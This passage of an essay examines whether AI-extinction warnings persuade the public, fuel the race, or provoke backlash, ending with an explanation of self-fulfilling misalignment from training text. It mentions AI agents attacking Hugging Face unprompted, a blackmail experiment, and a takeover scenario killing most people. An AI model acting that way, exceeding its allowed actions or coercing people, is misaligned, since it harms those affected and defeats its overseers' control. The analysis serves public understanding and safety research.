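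Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample. It is also an extreme and unfamiliar danger, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a real AI accident should make extinction warnings more persuasive.

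No experiment has shown that these theories apply to messages about AI, and the paper describes its use of them as inferential. Many laboratories also jointly tried to reproduce the best-known effect of terror management theory and did not find it (Klein and colleagues, *Many Labs 4*, 2022), although some of the theory's defenders dispute the analysis.

Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging for people who issue warnings. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect would put the average person who received such a message ahead of about 61 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. The messages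 worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single act instead of a lasting change of habit.

Most of those messages were about health, though. A frightened smoker can quit, and someone afraid of cancer can see a doctor. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone has no comparable option. They can sign a petition, which is at least a single act, but it does very little to protect them.

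Climate change is a closer comparison, because nobody can stop it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the consequences of warming increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. But the same facts reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting real trees. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a warning by how widely people share it. Coxon's resignation posts had an enormous audience, but its size doesn't show how many people did anything afterwards.

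### Which messages did people prefer?

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI directly. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did very well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

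According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last. Since no group went without messages, the test can't show whether an extinction message puts people off or just persuades them a little less than the others. It also used only three messages about extinction. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose between sentences on a screen. This matters for the winning theme too, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

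The test also measures average appeal, but a campaign needs a few very committed people as well as a sympathetic majority. Trippenbach and colleagues say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community, including themselves, to act. They conclude that such people are unusual, which is probably right, but a message that ranks last with the public might still be the best way to find them.

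### What happened to people who read or heard a warning?

Experiments that measure people's views before and after a warning come closer to showing whether it persuades them. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi showed readers, for example, made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), of New York University and Boston University, gave people much more to read. Their study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Most of the 815 Americans in the analysis read neutral articles. But to check that reading could change people's views at all, the researchers gave 97 of them a "Doomsday" packet. It contained seven or eight pages from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google,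 and Anthropic's report on its blackmail experiment.

People rated AI's effect on society less favourably after reading the packet, with the average falling from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change versus no change. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence, and the factors here were about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The packet didn't change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers.

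The result on loss of control is harder to interpret because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme (for example, that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI). Among people who read the Doomsday packet, agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. Among people who read the neutral packets, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The Doomsday packet may therefore have kept agreement higher than it would otherwise have been, but the paper doesn't test that comparison.

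The US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government funded the experiment, and neither had an obvious interest in making extinction warnings look effective. The experiment is good evidence that several pages of warnings can make people view AI more negatively within an hour. It didn't measure whether the change lasted, whether people gave AI a higher priority or whether they took any action.

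A survey at Harvard tested how an audience responded to the extinction argument in its most explicit form. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book, then discussed it with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded, their median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

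That makes the shift look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, some of them 20 points wide, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

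Soares measured the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title. Their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt they should give a higher number after listening to him, although the survey was anonymous. The event does show that the argument didn't put off people willing to listen for an hour, but most of the public will never listen to it for that long.

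### Who should deliver the warning?

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that hearing about an incident persuades people more than hearing that executives are worried. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in late July and in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in July heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

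In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering. Trippenbach and colleagues' reply about nuclear war would lead us to expect this result.

But the evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research or how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped.

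The result about executives is easier to believe because many people distrust the companies, and a warning from someone they distrust may sound like another sales pitch. In late September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Engagious also found in its first round that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Campaigners for these measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity, but those who want a moratorium probably do, because jobs and children's safety are weaker reasons to stop training frontier models.

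### What did Americans think by autumn 2026?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not mobilised the public. Around 60 per cent of people in various polls worried about losing control of AI, but that share was not growing. In the foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People rarely searched Google for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots.

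Ten months later, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after the company heads had called for a slower pace. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams described these groups together as the 63 per cent who thought AI could wipe out human society. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

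These totals are much higher than the 27 per cent in Jain's June poll, but the questions were different. Jain reported how many voters thought extinction likely. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred would not call extinction likely, but might call it a moderate risk and be very concerned about it, because the outcome would be so bad.

People were also more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order of concern. Most extinction warnings are about misalignment, so they emphasise the danger that worries the public less.

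Support for restrictions was broad, but how broad depended heavily on the choices pollsters offered. The table includes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

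| Source | Month in 2026 | Question or choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | June | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| The Blaze | September | Pause AI development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| The Straits Times | September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
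| Quinnipiac University | September | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Los Angeles Times | October | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for the temporary ban fell by two-thirds once people could choose safety standards instead. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician could fairly conclude from these polls that voters want AI companies to slow down and obey rules, but not that half the country is demanding a moratorium, even though 48 per cent chose a pause over carrying on.

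Public First asked the same questions in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 45 and 51 per cent favoured a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

### Did the warnings cause the worry?

A single poll in September can't show that September's warnings made people worried, because the same people may have been worried in August. The June poll, taken before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, suggests that many people were already worried. In it, 84 per cent of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, though the wording encouraged agreement by combining two claims and offering no counterargument.

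Polls repeated over several years also show that worry was rising well before September. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. In August, McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, reported that Americans had become increasingly worried over the years. Much of this worry was about work. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reported that 71 per cent of respondents to Pew's June survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a similar rise, from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026.

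Only a few poll questions allow a comparison of the months just before and just after the warnings. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI was having a negative effect on society, and 39 per cent said yes in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 per cent in August. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the rise could be chance, because the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll had a similar one, the margin on the difference is about 4 points. The rise is also small given that 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

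In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Views had already soured by then. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report on the March poll, described a growing number of Americans who saw more harm than good.

A looser comparison also suggests a small change at most. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC's October figure was 5 points higher, at 64 per cent, but that pollster surveyed all adults rather than just voters.

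YouGov's results point the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers its poll of 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after the same warnings. Both findings could well be right. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on society and daily life, and someone can become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether a chatbot is useful.

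The longest comparison of concern about extinction shows a political split. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share has since risen to 61 per cent among liberals but is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same years of warnings, so warnings alone can't explain the difference. But if the warnings had put conservatives off, we would expect their concern to have fallen by more than one point.

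These results are stronger evidence that warnings don't repel the public than that they persuade it. Worry rose or held steady through three years of warnings. But during the same years ChatGPT spread and people began to fear for their jobs, and in July an AI system attacked another company, so no poll can isolate the warnings' effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, with the same core questions, one in February and March and the other in June and July. A third survey by the center with those questions would allow a much better comparison of opinion before and after September.

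### Did worry turn into votes?

AI did not become one of the country's leading political issues by the midterm elections of 3 November. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation reached a new high in October as the issue Americans considered most important. At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for Gallup, reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI may still have climbed from the 6 per cent that Jain found in June, and 74 per cent of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll had expected it to become more important. But Trippenbach and colleagues' pessimism was much more accurate about salience than about worry.

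Data centres did become an election issue. The Los Angeles Times reported that they played a prominent role in major races before the midterms, and on 3 November some voters also decided ballot measures about them. The ballot campaigns were about long-standing complaints over utility bills, water and pollution. In the poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29 per cent of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24 per cent named blackouts, ahead of job losses at 21 per cent. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams reported in September, about 60 per cent of voters supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties. The ballots fit the argument that people act on dangers they can connect to their own lives. They are poor evidence that extinction warnings produce action, because a person who expects AI to be harmless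 still has a good reason to vote against a higher electricity bill.

However, bills and water may not fully explain the opposition to data centres. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no rules specific to AI, and 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with retraining for workers. None of those conditions would save water or lower bills. Some of the 19-point drop probably comes from people who like a compromise when a pollster offers one. The rest suggests that some voters opposed data centres as a way to object to AI itself, though the poll doesn't show whether they feared for their jobs or for humanity.

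## Have the warnings sped up the race or provoked a backlash?

Engineers, investors and defence officials hear extinction warnings too, and some may conclude that AI will soon be enormously powerful and that they should get it first. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up by insisting that it would soon change the world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make the companies rich, and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

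Marcus was building on an essay by Casey Mock, which the blogger BB quotes at length in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026). Mock was writing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. When talks over those limits collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who sees a McDonald's advert at every break and then rides past a McDonald's. Mock argues that the AI safety movement spent years telling Washington that whoever controls AI controls the future, and never considered what impulsive officials would do if they believed it.

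The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for this. A defence department would resist limits on how it uses almost any product, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression. He also writes that governments have taken the technology by force, but the Pentagon pushed Anthropic away and signed a contract with OpenAI. The history of the AI companies provides better evidence.

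### Did the warnings create the AI companies?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but much of what he wrote fits the historical record.

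Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence". Hassabis and Legg approached Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Legg shared the institute's fears and said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

OpenAI's founders gave the danger of AI as one reason for starting the organization. In their December 2015 announcement, they wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if built or used incorrectly. Altman had been blunter that May in an email to Musk, later released in litigation between them. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided the answer was almost definitely no, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

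Altman's case for a new company in that email depended on both a fear of AI and a belief that nobody can stop it. Someone who feared AI but thought governments could limit it might have lobbied for limits instead. So if the warnings are partly to blame for OpenAI's founding, so is the claim that restriction is impossible.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and pledged to be more careful about safety than their rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some of the safety movement's most influential donors were early investors in the company, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. The movement's grants also created a supply of talent for AI laboratories, universities and government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that people like him don't raise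 the alarm to help the companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many in the movement were too cosy with them.

It's harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Google started a small deep-learning project in 2011, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People could see that such models might be profitable without fearing extinction. But Google was slow to release a chatbot to the public until competition from ChatGPT pushed it to, so OpenAI probably started the commercial race earlier than it would otherwise have begun, though whether by one year or five is a guess.

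### Did they bring in the money?

Marcus's claim about investors is weaker, except as it applies to Anthropic's early backers. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear does. They add that much writing about catastrophe doesn't describe an all-powerful machine that every company must own. Some of it describes how criminals could use fairly ordinary models to help make biological weapons, which gives investors little reason to buy shares.

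The timing also doesn't fit very well with the idea that fear attracted investors. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that public talk of extinction had died down since the open letter of 2023, and that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. This was an impression rather than a count. Investment in AI kept growing through those quieter years, but if fear had attracted investors, we would expect their interest to have cooled too.

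However, if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's part in OpenAI's founding, the warnings contributed indirectly to ChatGPT, the OpenAI product that brought in the money. Marcus could therefore be wrong about publicity and still be partly right about the result.

### Did they start a contest between countries?

Officials might accept that AI will decide the fate of the world but ignore the risk that everyone dies. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial warned that doomsday talk fuels a race among nations and so makes conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely.

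At least one person has turned the safety movement's forecasts into an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a widely read series of essays in 2024 that superintelligence was probably only years away and that the United States had to build it before China did. He reached this conclusion even though he took the danger of misalignment seriously. He then started an investment fund based on similar forecasts.

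But the rivalry between the United States and China is older than the public campaign. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and five months before the open letter asking for a pause. Governments have also competed over semiconductors and telephone networks, which are not seen as threats to human survival. The two countries would very likely have competed over AI without Yudkowsky's warnings, though warnings may have made some officials more anxious to win.

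### Will people stop listening?

Marcus also worries that repeated alarms will leave the public unwilling to believe a true one. Critics often cite GPT-2, an early language model whose largest version OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it might help people produce spam and propaganda. Amodei was then OpenAI's research director. The company released that version about nine months later and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to The Indian Express. David Sacks made a similar complaint on a podcast in April 2026, saying Anthropic was very good at two things, releasing products and "scaring people".

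The problem may extend beyond AI. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay, places Coxon's resignation in a series of existential alarms that includes climate change and Covid. It argues that a warning based on a rising trend sounds like prophecy even when its author wants to prevent the outcome, and that people who shout about the danger early look mad.

There is little sign so far that people have stopped listening to the warnings, as they do in the fable. Six months after the centre said that the public had moved on, Coxon's posts drew an enormous audience, and Americans' worry about AI had grown in the meantime. The summer's real hacks got far less attention than Coxon's prediction, according to *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash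 Kapoor. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and that these ones did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is visceral.

Calmer warnings about AI might not work better. Marcus complains that doomsday noise drowned out calm predictions about AI, but governments also failed to act on most of the calm advice they received about pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the AI warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety, describe the pandemic case. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank reported a very real threat of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them.

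Warnings about unlikely disasters carry an extra risk to credibility. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't happen, in which case people who judge the warning only by the outcome will usually think it was wrong. The warning may still be justified, just as an engineer should report a bridge that has a one in five chance of collapse.

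### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued about whether people who warn of AI catastrophe should be believed. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considered formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He denied having insulted Alexander but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, such as one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

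Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter. He thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and clear accountability would help prevent these harms, and that doom scenarios do not. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them.

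Alexander replied by going through Pinker's forecasts. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a 2022 email discussion about GPT-3 in which Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander and Aaronson by its abilities. GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get over such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time of Alexander's reply an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

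Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on a given benchmark. Models that are better at one task therefore tend to be better at others. He grants that today's models are uneven, but expects that if they keep improving, they will eventually beat humans even at the tasks they are relatively bad at.

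Alexander has clearly won the argument about the growth of AI's abilities. This counts against sceptics who asked the public to ignore the warnings because language models were too stupid to matter. It doesn't settle whether a very capable AI would want to harm anyone. Pinker also objects that doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, and he could be right about that even if all his forecasts about language models were wrong.

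Alexander helped write "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In November, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the authors had named 2027 as the most likely year and that it was six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because 2027 is when AI overtakes humans in the scenario, and the killing comes in mid-2030. The authors' median estimates were also later than their most likely year. But they chose to put 2027 in the title, and few people will remember the median estimates if that year passes uneventfully.

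### How much of Marcus's argument survives?

Marcus's essay ends with a long list of language models' weaknesses, which he wrote in the summer of 2025. The models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He struggled to find any field in which they acted without human intervention. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. He concluded that forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not pass "the sniff test".

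Events contradicted much of this within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the Navier–Stokes solution is not menial work. Four months before the Hugging Face attack, Mock wrote that the doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". That claim is also harder to defend now, because the doomers had predicted that systems would do things their makers never intended. Marcus's point that unreliable systems are dangerous in war still holds. His doubt about the timing of AGI could also still prove right, since two to three years from the summer of 2025 have not yet passed.

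The own-goal argument can also still be made, but in a different form. Marcus thinks the warnings were harmful because they oversold a weak technology and gave companies power they hadn't earned. Now that the technology has proved powerful, it's much harder to say that the companies owe their position to hype. But the temptation to race is greater when the prize is real, so an accurate warning that AI will be immensely powerful could speed up the race more than an exaggerated one. People who issue such warnings can reply that governments and companies would have noticed such a powerful technology anyway, and that silence would only have left the public less prepared.

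### The political reaction

President Trump responded to the September calls for a slowdown in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He suggested that slowing down the American industry would help China and added that "whoever wins AI wins". Huang also rejects predictions of an apocalypse, but has said that companies should slow down if they think their own systems are becoming uncontrollable.

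Trump's remarks show that an official can think AI is all-important without believing it is dangerous. They are poor evidence that the September warnings caused a backlash, because his administration was already hostile to such warnings. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

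China's response was also hostile. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Amodei had paired his appeal with a call for chip controls, and had tied the pace of any slowdown to the democracies' lead over China. The Global Times was therefore objecting to a plan that would keep China behind, and might have reacted differently to one that treated both countries alike.

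Some critics in the American industry went well beyond disagreeing about the pace of AI development. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called one strain of thinking about AI safety "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown in milder terms, saying that companies already had strong reasons to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

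The most organised opposition is political spending. Super PACs (American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have attacked the safety movement as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. One of these groups, Leading the Future, announced in late 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a bill on the safety of frontier models. Sacks has since started his own super PAC.

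An industry will usually spend money to fight rules that could cost it more, whatever its opponents argue. Tobacco and oil companies did so against people who never mentioned extinction. But the label "doomer" helps groups fighting AI rules present ordinary safety measures as the demands of a fringe. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

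The opposition weakened slightly after September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, according to a New York Times headline that Liron Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Shapira also lists a report of a split among Trump's senior aides over AI policy.

### What did the warnings achieve?

Britain's AI Safety Institute has the clearest connection to an extinction warning. In a speech in October 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement from that May and announced the institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still tests frontier models. The warnings were probably not the only cause, because the institute grew out of a taskforce on such models that the government had announced in April 2023, a month before the statement.

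In September 2025, California Governor Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law is a milder successor to a bill he vetoed the year before. It deals with the dangers that the warnings describe, including loss of control, but that alone doesn't prove the warnings got it passed.

By 12 October 2026, weeks after Trump's call to Huang, the heads of leading AI companies had met at the White House and agreed to new internal controls, independent audits and more board oversight. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) welcomed the agreement as a useful start. The editorial rejects talk of extinction and blames the summer's incidents mainly on poor oversight and engineering, but it also urges Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially,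 to clarify who is liable for harm, and to pay for alignment research. In this case, the alarm seems to have helped get even people who think it exaggerated to consider safety rules. However, the White House agreement is voluntary, and the Hugging Face attack had given officials a reason to act before Coxon wrote anything.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers".

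Some evidence suggests that the alleged attacker was worried about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, says in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* that the man had also joined the group's online chat server and written about 30 messages there. Shapira recalled from memory that some of the messages hinted at taking matters into his own hands, and said that others on the server told him clearly that this was not what they did. These details make fear of AI a plausible motive, but they don't establish why he allegedly acted or whether any particular warning influenced him.

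Critics of the movement often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* about airstrikes on data centres. Shapira's guest, the short seller Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" over it. The article is about governments enforcing an agreement, and it does not support private attacks on executives. Still, someone convinced that a few companies are about to kill everyone could decide that ordinary rules against violence no longer apply. Very few of the millions of people who have heard the warnings have turned to violence, so the attack is a poor reason to call the warnings incitement. But people who issue them should still reject violence explicitly, as the members of PauseAI's server did by Shapira's account.

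## Can writing about AI catastrophe make AI systems behave worse?

People who warn of AI catastrophe publish most of their arguments online, where AI companies collect text to train language models. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of AI systems that lie, seize power and resist shutdown might start to behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is large, the warnings could help cause the misalignment they describe, even if they have no bad effect on human readers.

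### How could a description change behaviour?

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run a huge collection of text through the model and adjust its parameters until it gets good at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. In post-training, they turn it into a helpful assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the good answers it produces.

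When a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model continues it according to the patterns in its training text. If most of the AI systems in the training text are treacherous, a treacherous continuation becomes more likely. The training text needn't contain examples of the exact situation. For example, a model trained on articles saying that a certain chatbot always replies in German may reply in German when a user addresses it by that chatbot's name.

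The idea developed in essays before anyone tested it properly. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus described language models as simulators that can produce many different characters. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this to text about dangerous AI in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Three months later, *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argued that developers had left the assistant's character largely undefined, so writing about AI, including safety researchers' own stories about AI turning on humans, fills the gap. Anthropic now calls a version of this theory the "persona selection model" and credits janus, nostalgebraist and several others with the ideas behind it. Turner, however, described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science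 fiction could be a problem*.

### The controlled study

The first controlled test came in January 2026. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with frontier models, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

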